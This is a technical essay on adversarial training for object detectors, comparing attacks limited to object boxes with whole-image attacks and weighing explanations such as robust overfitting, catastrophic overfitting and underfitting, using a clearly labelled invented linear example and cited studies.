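Every box attack is also a whole-input attack, so R_box(θ_W) can't exceed R_whole(θ_W). A detector that was nearly immune to whole-input attacks would therefore be nearly immune to box attacks too. But if a trained detector still does badly against whole-input attacks, this bound is too loose to be of much use, and an undefended model's risk under a box attack can easily be lower than the bound.

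Ideal whole-input training cannot increase the loss under the attack it trained on. Early fusion on Waymo seems to be an exception, though the rule doesn't apply exactly because it concerns training loss, not mAP. That result needs an explanation in which training falls short of the ideal.

### A linear model with two masks

A simple model shows how whole-input training can make box attacks more damaging even when training is ideal. A classifier must decide from measurements, called features, whether an image contains a car (y = +1) or not (y = −1). Feature i has the value yμᵢ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, so a larger μᵢ makes it more informative. The classifier predicts a car if the weighted sum of the features, w·x, is positive. Its margin, y(w·x), is positive whenever the prediction is correct.

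The attacker's best move is to shift every permitted feature by the full budget ε against the sign of its weight. This gives

attacked margin = y(w·x) − ε Σ|wᵢ|, summed over the features in the mask

Before the attack, the margin has mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The accuracy under attack is therefore

Φ( (w·μ − ε Σ|wᵢ|) / (σ‖w‖) )

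where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive this kind of ratio and find the weights that maximise it when the attacker may change every feature. The same reasoning works with a mask. If every μᵢ is positive, a negative weight can only do harm, so the numerator is a sum of terms wᵢ(μᵢ − ε) inside the mask and wᵢμᵢ outside it. For a given ‖w‖, the sum is largest when the weights are proportional to these reduced or unreduced means, with zero wherever μᵢ − ε is negative:

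- inside the mask, wᵢ ∝ max(μᵢ − ε, 0)
- outside the mask, wᵢ ∝ μᵢ

The attack in effect subtracts ε from each feature's usefulness, so the best classifier ignores any feature whose usefulness was ε or less. A theorem in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, by Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), covers any closed, convex and symmetric set of perturbations, including those restricted by a box mask. It also shows that no non-linear classifier could do better here if the two classes are equally common.

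The following numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. Let there be 100 object features with μ = 0.05 and 900 background features with μ = 0.015, such as patches of road that make a car slightly more likely. Let the noise be σ = 0.2 and the budget ε = 0.02. The undefended model uses w = μ, so w·μ = 100 × 0.05² + 900 × 0.015² = 0.4525. A box attack subtracts 0.02 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.1 from this. The noise in the margin is 0.2 × √0.4525 = 0.1345, the ratio is 0.3525/0.1345 = 2.62, and Φ(2.62) is 99.6%. The other accuracies follow in the same way:

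| Training | Object weight | Background weight | Clean | Box attack | Whole-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.015 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 73% |
| Box-only | 0.03 | 0.015 | 99.94% | 99.7% | 58% |
| Whole-input | 0.03 | 0 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Whole-input training does far better than the alternatives against the attack it trained on, but clearly worse than no defence against the milder box attack. The trained model ignores all 900 background features because each is weaker than the attack budget, so a whole-input attack could reverse them. Together, these features supply 45% of the undefended model's average margin, and a box attack can't change them. By ignoring them, the trained model loses reliable evidence, and its error rate under a box attack is 6.7%, compared with 0.4% for the undefended model.

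Box-only training reduces the object weights but not the background weights, which raises the background's share of the margin from 45% to 57%. As a result, the model becomes slightly more robust to box attacks but more vulnerable to whole-input attacks.

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes this kind of shift as a game. It distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which only tend to accompany it. If a model uses only core features, the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on them, so the spurious features have the advantage of being less perturbed. This happens when the budget limits the total change. If the budget instead limits the change to each value separately, the attacker can also perturb the spurious features without perturbing the core features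 less, and the advantage normally disappears.

The advantage returns if the spurious features have a larger scale, because multiplying a feature by ten has the same effect as dividing the attacker's budget for it by ten. A box mask cuts the attacker's budget for the background to zero. By this argument, box-only training should make a model rely more on the background, though only measurements can show whether this happens in real detectors.

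When the attack budget ε is above 0.05, box-only training in the invented example shifts all the weight away from the object features. The classifier then recognises cars entirely from their surroundings, and it is still 98.8% accurate, both on clean data and under box attacks. It would presumably fail in places where the roads look different.

Whole-input training discards whichever features are individually weakest. In the example these are the background features, but in other cases they may not be. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Perturbations with a limit on each value often reduced the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature. When that feature almost always agreed with the label, they could still reduce reliance on it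 if the core feature was easier to read, but could increase it if the spurious feature was easier. The experiments used only synthetic data.

The linear model fits several of Wang and colleagues' camera results. In both, whole-input training reduces performance on clean data more than box-only training does. Against box attacks, box-only training barely improves on no defence, and whole-input training does badly. The model cannot explain their joint-training result, in which box-only training usually won even against whole-input attacks. In the table, box-only training loses to whole-input training against those attacks, 58% to 93%.

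### Region and strength change together

When ε limits the change to each value, the total perturbation can still grow with the number of values changed. If an attacker changes k values by ε each, the perturbation's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is ε√k. A box that covers 4% of an image therefore allows a perturbation one fifth (√0.04) as long as the whole image allows at the same ε. A defender who trains with ε = 2 in the box would have to use ε = 0.4 on the whole image to allow the same length.

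Wang and colleagues used ε = 2 for attacks on object regions and on the whole input, so their comparison changed the attack's strength as well as its region. Wang, Pan and Wang correct for a related problem when they compare a limit on each value of the perturbation with a limit on its Euclidean length. They multiply the per-value limit by √d, where d is the number of features, to get the Euclidean limit.

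The invented example shows how much this could matter. Its box holds a tenth of the features, so the matching whole-input budget is 0.02 × √0.1 = 0.0063. Whole-input training at that budget keeps some weight on the background, and against the original attacks with ε = 0.02 it gives these results:

| Training | Clean | Box attack | Whole-input attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-only, ε = 0.02 | 99.94% | 99.7% | 58% |
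| Whole-input, ε = 0.02 | 99.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Whole-input, ε = 0.0063 | 99.95% | 99.3% | 82% |

Weakening the whole-input training removes most of the harm. The error rate under a box attack falls to 0.7%, about a ninth of what it was after full-strength training, though still slightly above the undefended model's 0.4%. The weaker training also beats no defence against full-strength whole-input attacks, by 82% to 73%. In this example, most of the gap between the two masks comes from attack strength rather than region. The same could be true of Wang and colleagues' detectors, and a small experiment would settle it.

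One could also match two attacks by choosing budgets that lower the undefended model's score equally, rather than by giving them equal length. The damage to a linear model is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in the mask. If all weights were equal, an attack on the whole image would be five times as long as one on a 4% box at the same ε, but it would do 25 times as much damage. In the invented example, matching by damage gives ε = 0.0054, close to the 0.0063 from equal length, because the background weights are small. The two methods might disagree badly for a real detector, so a careful comparison would report several budgets for each mask.

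In 2017, Lu and colleagues made a Faster R-CNN face detector miss a face by slightly perturbing the whole photograph. They also made it miss the face by perturbing only the face region, but this took slightly larger changes. One photograph is little evidence of how much stronger the perturbation generally needs to be, but it shows that an attacker who can't alter the background can compensate with a stronger perturbation.

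### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The linear model's loss of clean accuracy is an example of a more general result. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some data distributions, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from.

Their example has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p = 0.95, and d weak features, each with mean ηy and noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature's mean from η to −η, after which the average is nearly always wrong. The strong feature, at ±1, hardly notices such a change. A classifier can use it alone and be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, or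 pool the weak features and collapse under attack. The theorem covers everything in between. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ p/(1 − p)

which is 19δ here. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while the robust one did not. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

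A mild attack resembles clean data, which helps explain the puzzle about masks. It leaves most of the weak features intact, so a model that has lost clean accuracy in becoming robust to a strong attack usually loses accuracy under a mild one as well.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that this theorem describes real images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the two classes overlap, so some inputs are ambiguous. To see how far apart real classes are, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest two training images with different labels differed by 0.212 of the brightness range, while attacks typically use a budget of 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images,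 the separation was at least about three times the usual budget in all four datasets they examined.

If classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a perfectly accurate classifier that resists every perturbation up to r. One paper concludes from this that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" and attributes it to training methods that generalise poorly. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but 83.5% on test images, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Under attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 percentage points.

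Their remedy was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

This result corrects the claim that the trade-off is inevitable, but it is only an existence proof. Building the classifier it describes requires knowing exactly where each class lies, which no finite dataset reveals. The measurements also come from whole-image classification. The correct output of a detector is a list of boxes, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for two such lists to belong to separate classes. The trade-off may well be avoidable in principle and still affect every current detector.

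Class imbalance creates a further trade-off, which Dobriban and colleagues show to persist with unlimited data. It may matter for detectors, because almost every place where a detector looks for an object contains none. Suppose that a single feature averages +2 for an object and −2 for no object, with noise of 1, and that objects make up a share π = 0.1 of cases. The best classifier reports an object when the feature exceeds

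ln((1 − π)/π) / (2(μ − ε))

The threshold is 0.55 with no attack and rises to 1.10 with ε = 1. On clean data, the robust classifier then finds 82% of the objects, while the ordinary one finds 93%.

This formula assumes that the attacker can perturb both objects and background. A box mask perturbs only the objects, so the same calculation lowers the threshold to 0.23. The classifier then finds 96% of objects on clean data, and false alarms rise from 0.5% to 1.3%. Training with a box mask may therefore make a detector report objects more readily, while training with a whole-input mask may make it report them less readily. This may explain only a little of what Wang and colleagues saw, because their attack targets the position of the box and not the confidence score.

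### When there is too little data

All of this theory assumes that training finds the best possible model, which rules out adversarial training making a model less robust to the attack used in training. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) drops that assumption and proves that this can happen.

In the paper's linear example, one feature carries the whole signal, with the value r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other. The remaining features are pure noise, and they outnumber the training examples, so a classifier can fit every training label from the noise alone. The attacker may change only the signal, by up to ε. Training picks the classifier with the largest margin on the perturbed examples. Before rescaling, the signal's weight in this classifier is proportional to r − 2ε, while the noise's weight doesn't depend on ε. With r = 12 and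 ε = 4.5, the signal's weight relative to the noise is a quarter of what it would be without the attack.

The adversarially trained classifier is less sensitive to the attack because it relies less on the attacked feature. But it makes so many more mistakes on clean data that its total error under attack also rises. Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal in neural networks. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, training against attacks that black out a 2 × 2 square of pixels gave a higher error under those attacks than ordinary training did. With enough images, adversarial training helped.

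Tsipras and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result. When training images were few, their adversarially trained networks were more accurate on clean data, most clearly for handwritten digits. But their attacks made small changes to every pixel, which mostly discourages a network from relying on faint patterns that often arise by chance in a small dataset, whereas blacking out part of an object removes real information about what it is.

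Clarysse and colleagues show that a defence can fail against the attack it was trained on when data are scarce. This could be relevant to the fusion detectors, which learned from a tenth of the Waymo frames, many of them near-duplicates, but it doesn't explain why whole-image training was the one that failed. In their theory, the harm comes from attacks aimed at the object itself, and of the two masks, the box is the one that targets the object. If this were the main effect, box-only training should have suffered more.

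## Is the failure of whole-input training really overfitting?

A model overfits, in the usual sense, when it does much better on its training data than on new data of the same kind. Wang and colleagues use the word more loosely when they blame overfitting for the failure of whole-input training. They call the oversized boxes "adversarial overfitting" and say that training on an unrealistically strong attack makes a detector too conservative. They publish no scores on the training data, so readers can't check for overfitting in the usual sense.

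At least four different failures could go by this name. They should look different under a multi-step attack with the same mask and budget as in training:

| Failure | Clean test score | Attacked training data | Attacked test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | Little changed | Score keeps rising | Score peaks, then falls |
| Catastrophic overfitting | High, often rising | Sudden drop to near zero | Sudden drop to near zero |
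| Fitting one threat model | Often lower | High score | Fairly high, but low under other attacks |
| Underfitting | Low | Low score | Low score |

For early fusion on Waymo, scores were low on both clean data and attacked test data. This looks most like underfitting, but the scores on attacked training data are missing.

### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained image classifiers with PGD and tested them throughout training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% and then fell to 48.6%, while accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Stopping training early, when accuracy on held-out attacked images was highest, worked about as well as any other single remedy they tested.

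Robust overfitting usually does not lower clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 run, it rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes the lost robustness to memorised noise. The network still classifies the affected test images correctly when they are clean, but its accuracy on them drops steeply as the attack budget grows.

Overfitting can't easily explain why a detector lost 45% of its clean score, or why early fusion ended up less robust than the undefended model. The overfitted CIFAR-10 classifier still got 48.6% of attacked images right, while undefended classifiers get almost none.

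The training schedule also makes robust overfitting less likely. Wang and colleagues trained for 25 passes through the data with a cyclic learning rate, in which the size of the weight updates rises and then falls. Rice and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and a cyclic schedule of 50 passes avoided robust overfitting. It returned with more passes, and too few passes gave a worse model.

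The budget of ε = 2 is less informative. It is small, and *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) found no robust overfitting with weak attacks and a lot with strong ones. But some of the worst cases in Rice and colleagues' experiments came from ImageNet with a budget of only 4/255, where accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Clean accuracy also fell, though it fluctuated widely. A small budget may not prevent robust overfitting when the images are large.

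Some robust overfitting therefore remains possible. The detectors learned from a tenth of the Waymo frames, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning. Wang and colleagues' longer training run doesn't settle the matter, because they report only that it didn't improve robustness, which would be true whether robustness levelled off or fell.

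### Catastrophic overfitting

Wang and colleagues trained with a one-step attack, and this kind of training can fail much more abruptly. Their method comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which also named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images, while the network still resists the one-step attack. One of the failed CIFAR-10 classifiers in that paper was right on 86.05% of clean images and 0.00% of images attacked with PGD.

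FGSM's single step finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays the same throughout the permitted range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested whether it does by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. The one-step attack no longer found damaging perturbations, so the network no longer trained on any.

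In a network with four filters, the failure was traced to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero largely restored gradient alignment.

Wang and colleagues start FGSM from a random perturbation, which was supposed to prevent this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start helps only by making the average perturbation smaller. With a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under attack, about the same as the 45.6% reached with a random start. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was zero at 10/255.

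These budgets are well above ε = 2. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no catastrophic overfitting at 2/255 or 4/255, even without a random start. The detectors' scores don't look like catastrophic overfitting either, because it usually leaves clean accuracy high, and the same training made the late-fusion and camera-only detectors more robust to whole-image PGD attacks. Catastrophic overfitting is therefore an unlikely explanation for the camera results, although detectors differ enough from classifiers that this is worth checking directly.

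*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) makes the collapse easier to recognise. Pan saved a CIFAR-10 classifier every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust version of the network to the collapsed one. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path while robustness fell by 69–77%, so training had almost no tendency to push the weights back.

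The robust version in that experiment was a running average of the network's recent weights, which changed much more slowly than the weights did. Pan resets the weights to this average whenever robustness on validation images drops sharply. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. The method depends on extra loss terms that keep the average robust, and it doesn't work for plain FGSM training.

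Other studies explain the collapse differently:

- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular output. In their account, the perturbations come to act as weak triggers that distinguish the classes.
- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. It suggests that a more gradual version of this forgetting underlies robust overfitting.

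The backdoor account implies that box-only training is riskier than whole-input training, because perturbations confined to the correct box can reveal its location. A detector that relied on this cue should do badly on clean images, which lack it. But box-only training gave better clean scores than whole-input training, so reliance on the cue doesn't seem to have been a major problem.

Older remedies for catastrophic overfitting include GradAlign, a penalty from Andriushchenko and Flammarion that keeps nearby gradients aligned. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) checks for a collapse every 20 batches and switches temporarily to PGD if it finds one. Adding more noise to the attack helps at moderate budgets, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that it still fails at larger ones. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers,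 and there seems to be no published study of catastrophic overfitting in object detectors.

### Fitting one threat model

Wang and colleagues' own explanation, that the whole-image attacker is unrealistically strong, is closest to this one.

A detector can fit one threat model without overfitting in the usual sense, as the classifier did in the invented linear example. That classifier's training was ideal, so more data wouldn't help, but training it against a different threat model would.

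Evidence from other detectors suggests that robustness to one attack may not carry over to another. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) point out that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on one attack objective, one budget and one loss. They modified SSD, a one-stage detector, by limiting how much most of its layers can amplify a change in their input. When they adversarially trained both versions on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the modified detector scored up to 15 points higher in mAP on attacks that neither had trained on, so ordinary adversarial training had evidently left a lot of room for improvement against unfamiliar attacks. They didn't limit the part of the detector that predicts box positions, which Wang and colleagues attack, so the gain might be smaller against their attack.

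*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) describes earlier work that trained classifiers against gradually stronger attacks. According to the paper, this method overcomes overfitting to particular attacks.

The late-fusion results on Waymo fit the overfitting explanation well, since whole-image training made that detector more robust to whole-image attacks but not to box attacks. The early-fusion results don't fit it, because that detector became less robust to the attack it had trained on. The joint-training results are also hard to reconcile with it, because detectors trained on car boxes usually beat those trained on whole inputs, even against whole-input attacks.

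### Underfitting

A detector underfits if it can't learn to draw correct boxes on perturbed training images. This can happen if the network is too small, the training is too short or badly tuned, or the attack is too strong.

Underfitting would explain why early fusion did worse on both clean and attacked images. It could also explain the joint-training results. If the whole-input task was too hard to learn but the box-only task wasn't, the box-trained detector could do better against both kinds of attack, provided some of its robustness carried over to the background.

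The initial weights also seem to matter. Whole-image training did much less harm to early fusion's clean score on KITTI, where the detectors started from weights learned on Waymo instead of random ones. But the datasets also differ, so this comparison is suggestive at best. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) found that detectors did better on both clean and attacked images when they started from adversarially pre-trained networks.

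The oversized boxes may be a symptom of underfitting too. Suppose that a car's true box is a square with sides of length 1. The detector predicts a square with the same centre and sides of length p, and an attacker can lengthen or shorten those sides by up to s. If the attacker shrinks the box below its true size, the IoU is (p − s)². If the attacker enlarges it, the IoU is 1/(p + s)². The worst case is best when the two are equal, which gives

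p = √(1 + s²)

This is always greater than 1, so a detector trained to do well in the worst case should draw boxes that are slightly too large. With s = 0.1 the excess is only 0.5%. With s = 0.75 the sides are 25% too long, and the IoU on a clean image is 0.64, below Waymo's threshold of 0.7 for vehicles. Under these assumptions, boxes become far too large only if the detector has not learned to resist the attack and the attacker can still move their edges a long way. But Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single street scene, so it is unclear how common oversized boxes were.

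Some of the evidence goes against underfitting:

- The longer training run brought no extra robustness, so the schedule probably wasn't just too short. The network could still have been too small or the attack too strong. Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the longer run improved the clean score.
- The camera-only detector became more robust with the same budget and schedule. Early fusion uses almost the same network with two extra input channels, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation.
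- Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with one-step attacks on the whole image at 2/255. After only 15 passes it was right on 43.4% of images attacked with PGD. This budget is therefore learnable in some settings, though ImageNet offers far more varied training data and a classifier doesn't have to place the edges of a box.

Underfitting still matches the early-fusion and joint-training results better than the other three explanations. The late-fusion results look more like those of a detector that has fitted one threat model, and both could be happening at once.

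### Measurements that would decide between them

Scores on attacked training images would help most in deciding whether the failure is overfitting. Researchers could save each detector at intervals during training and run the same PGD attack on training and test scenes. Low scores on both would indicate underfitting, and a growing gap between them would indicate robust overfitting. If both PGD scores suddenly fell to near zero while the score under FGSM rose, the cause would be catastrophic overfitting.

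The PGD attack must be strong enough for this to work. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the classifier was 86% accurate under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack defeated it. Li, Chen and Hu found a similar problem with a published defence for detectors, whose reported average precision under attack was 41.5. It fell to 0.7 when they used smaller PGD steps with the same budget. Researchers should also repeat each training run several times, since catastrophic overfitting can occur in only some runs.

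Another test is to train with a multi-step attack instead of FGSM. If whole-image training then works, the one-step attack caused the failure. However, ten-step PGD needs about ten times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. A check that needs less computation is to compare the losses that FGSM and PGD cause on the same images during training. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment, the PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss before the collapse.

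Training at several budgets, such as ε = 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, would show whether the attack was too strong to learn from. Underfitting should ease steadily as the budget shrinks, while catastrophic overfitting should appear abruptly above some threshold. These runs would also provide the missing comparison between whole-image and box-only attacks of equal strength.

Finally, researchers could repeat the comparison with a larger or pre-trained network. If underfitting was the problem, scores on attacked *training* images should rise. Higher test scores alone would be ambiguous, because Rice and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust on test images but still overfitted. If the larger detector learned to resist whole-image attacks but still did worse than a box-trained one against box attacks, the remaining gap would probably come from the choice of threat model.

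## Does the trained region change how much a model relies on the background?

The linear model with invented numbers predicts that a classifier will rely less on the background after whole-input training and more after box-only training. Experimenters can test this on photographs of single objects by changing the object and the background separately and seeing which change harms the classifier's performance more.

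The evidence only partly supports the prediction. Whole-image training often made classifiers rely *more* on the background, especially when training limited the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value. Training on perturbed backgrounds did make classifiers less sensitive to background attacks. But there seems to be no published test of training a classifier on perturbations of the object alone, which would be the counterpart to box-only training. Most of the experiments were also done before 2025, mainly from 2019 to 2022, on convolutional networks that are now old.

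### Why whole-image training could increase reliance on the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, who distinguish core features from spurious ones, study a linear regression in which the best undefended model uses only the core features. They prove that adversarial training minimises

c₂s² + (c₁s + ε‖θ‖)²

where s² is the mean squared error on clean data, c₁ is about 0.80, c₂ is about 0.36, and ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights. The attacker's budget determines how to measure that size. If the budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length (an ℓ2 limit), the size is the Euclidean length of the weights. If it limits the change to each value (an ℓ∞ limit), the size is the sum of the absolute weights.

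Suppose a model can either put a weight of 1 on a core feature or put 0.5 on that feature and 0.5 on a spurious one. Splitting the weight reduces its Euclidean length from 1 to 0.71, so an attack with an ℓ2 limit does less damage. The sum of the absolute weights stays at 1, so splitting doesn't help against an attack with an ℓ∞ limit. But if the spurious feature has three times the scale, a weight of 0.17 on it has the same effect as 0.5 did, and the sum falls to 0.67. Training with an ℓ∞ limit then favours using the spurious feature too.

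Wang and colleagues trained their fusion detectors against camera attacks with an ℓ∞ limit, so the ℓ∞ results are the more relevant ones here.

Wang, Pan and Wang's 2026 analysis found that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature, but they tested this under narrow conditions. Their data had two features with noise of 1 and means between 0.5 and 3, and the perturbation budget was 0.01, at most 2% of a feature's mean. They trained one classifier on clean data, perturbed the data to fool it, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. Full adversarial training gave a similar pattern. They show the accuracy gains only as colours on a chart. In the invented linear example, the budget is larger than the background features' means, so these results are weak evidence about that case.

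### Swapping the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then tested twenty adversarially trained ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. All had been trained on whole ImageNet photographs, ten with ℓ2 limits on the perturbations and ten with ℓ∞ limits.

One test used ImageNet-9, which pastes objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. The backgrounds come from other images of the same class in one version and from images of a random class in the other. Comparing accuracy on the two versions shows how much accuracy a classifier loses when the background stops matching the object.

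The other test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto landscapes. In 95% of the training images, land birds appear on land and waterbirds on water. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network on these images, then measured how much accuracy the network lost on birds in the wrong habitat.

The table shows how many adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than the standard model with the same architecture:

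| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results agree with the theory. The ℓ∞ counts alone look random, but the losses grew almost steadily with the training budget, which chance wouldn't explain. This trend is hard to reconcile with the invented linear example, where a larger budget makes whole-input training discard more of the weak background features.

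Some ℓ∞ models seemed to rely less on the background than standard models. The researchers' theory can't explain this, because its undefended model doesn't use spurious features, so training can't reduce that use. The invented example can explain it, because its undefended model does use the background, but neither the theory nor the example explains the whole pattern.

Differences in accuracy complicate these comparisons. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ∞ budget classified 54.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, while the standard one classified 75.8% correctly. A less accurate classifier has less accuracy to lose, which can hide its reliance on the background. As a share of accuracy on matching backgrounds, the drop on ImageNet-9 was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget and 9.7% for the standard one. However, *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a finding that more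 accurate models rely less on backgrounds, so some of the extra reliance might come from lower accuracy in general rather than adversarial training itself.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared adversarially trained and standard classifiers on two sets of photographs that are harder than ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to the whole image, while ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and settings. On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained classifiers kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy as the standard ones, but on ObjectNet they kept a smaller share. The researchers attribute the difference to the broken links between objects and their usual surroundings in ObjectNet.

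ObjectNet changes the angle of view as well as the background, so the objects themselves look different and it isn't a clean test of reliance on the background. Its images are also cluttered. *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) found that cropping them to the object's bounding box raised the accuracy of standard classifiers by about 20–30 percentage points.

Relying on spurious evidence can also protect a model. In another experiment, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted most images from half of the CIFAR-10 classes red and most from the other half green. An ordinarily trained classifier was more accurate under attack when the tint matched the class more reliably, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images. The tint was a quarter of the brightness range, which a faint perturbation can't easily cancel. This fits the idea that an undefended detector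 resists box attacks partly by using evidence from outside the box.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Another way to measure reliance is to corrupt one region and see how much accuracy falls. For this purpose, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with the outline of every object marked. They added random noise to either the object or the background and calculated

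relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_o) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_b is accuracy with a noisy background, a_o is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. Accuracies of 80% and 60% give a sensitivity of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. Accuracies of 90% and 70% give 0.5, because the same gap takes up more of the available room. A low value means that a classifier relies relatively heavily on the background.

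Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest values of any model group and were among the models that lost the most accuracy when the background was plain grey. All of these ResNets were trained with ℓ2 limits. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted the noise for region size, so the finding doesn't simply reflect differences in size between backgrounds and objects.

They saw little effect from the size of the training budget. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, who tested more models on the same photographs, found that sensitivity to the object fell as the ℓ2 budget grew and also fell with ℓ∞ training.

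Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, made a similar measurement on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using masks of the image features that belong to the object. On their version of the scale, the average for ResNets fell from 0.44 with standard training to 0.38 with adversarial training. With 1,000 classes, however, the decrease was consistent for ℓ2 training but not for ℓ∞ training.

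Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest that backgrounds separate ten very different classes more clearly than they separate 1,000 classes, many of them similar. With 1,000 classes, a small perturbation might be enough to make one class's background resemble another's. This explanation agrees with the invented linear example, in which ℓ∞ training keeps a background feature only if its usefulness exceeds the budget. But it is a conjecture, because nobody measured the strength of the background features directly.

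The data may matter more than the training method. *Corner Cases* cites earlier work that reached this conclusion about reliance on spurious features in general.

### Training on the background alone

In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019) did the opposite of box-only training and perturbed only the pixels outside the middle of each image. This treats the middle as the object, which is crude but probably often about right for small photographs of single objects.

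The table gives the average loss of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, where lower is better. The paper reports the losses on clean images multiplied by 100, as 21.4, 21.1 and 40.5.

| Training | Clean images | Background attack | Whole-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.214 | 2.96 | 54.0 |
| Background only | 0.211 | 0.23 | 45.4 |
| Whole image | 0.405 | 0.52 | 2.3 |

Background-only training kept the clean loss at its normal level, whereas whole-image training nearly doubled it. Attacks on the background also barely affected the background-trained classifier. But it had almost no protection against whole-image attacks, where its loss of 45 means it was still confidently wrong.

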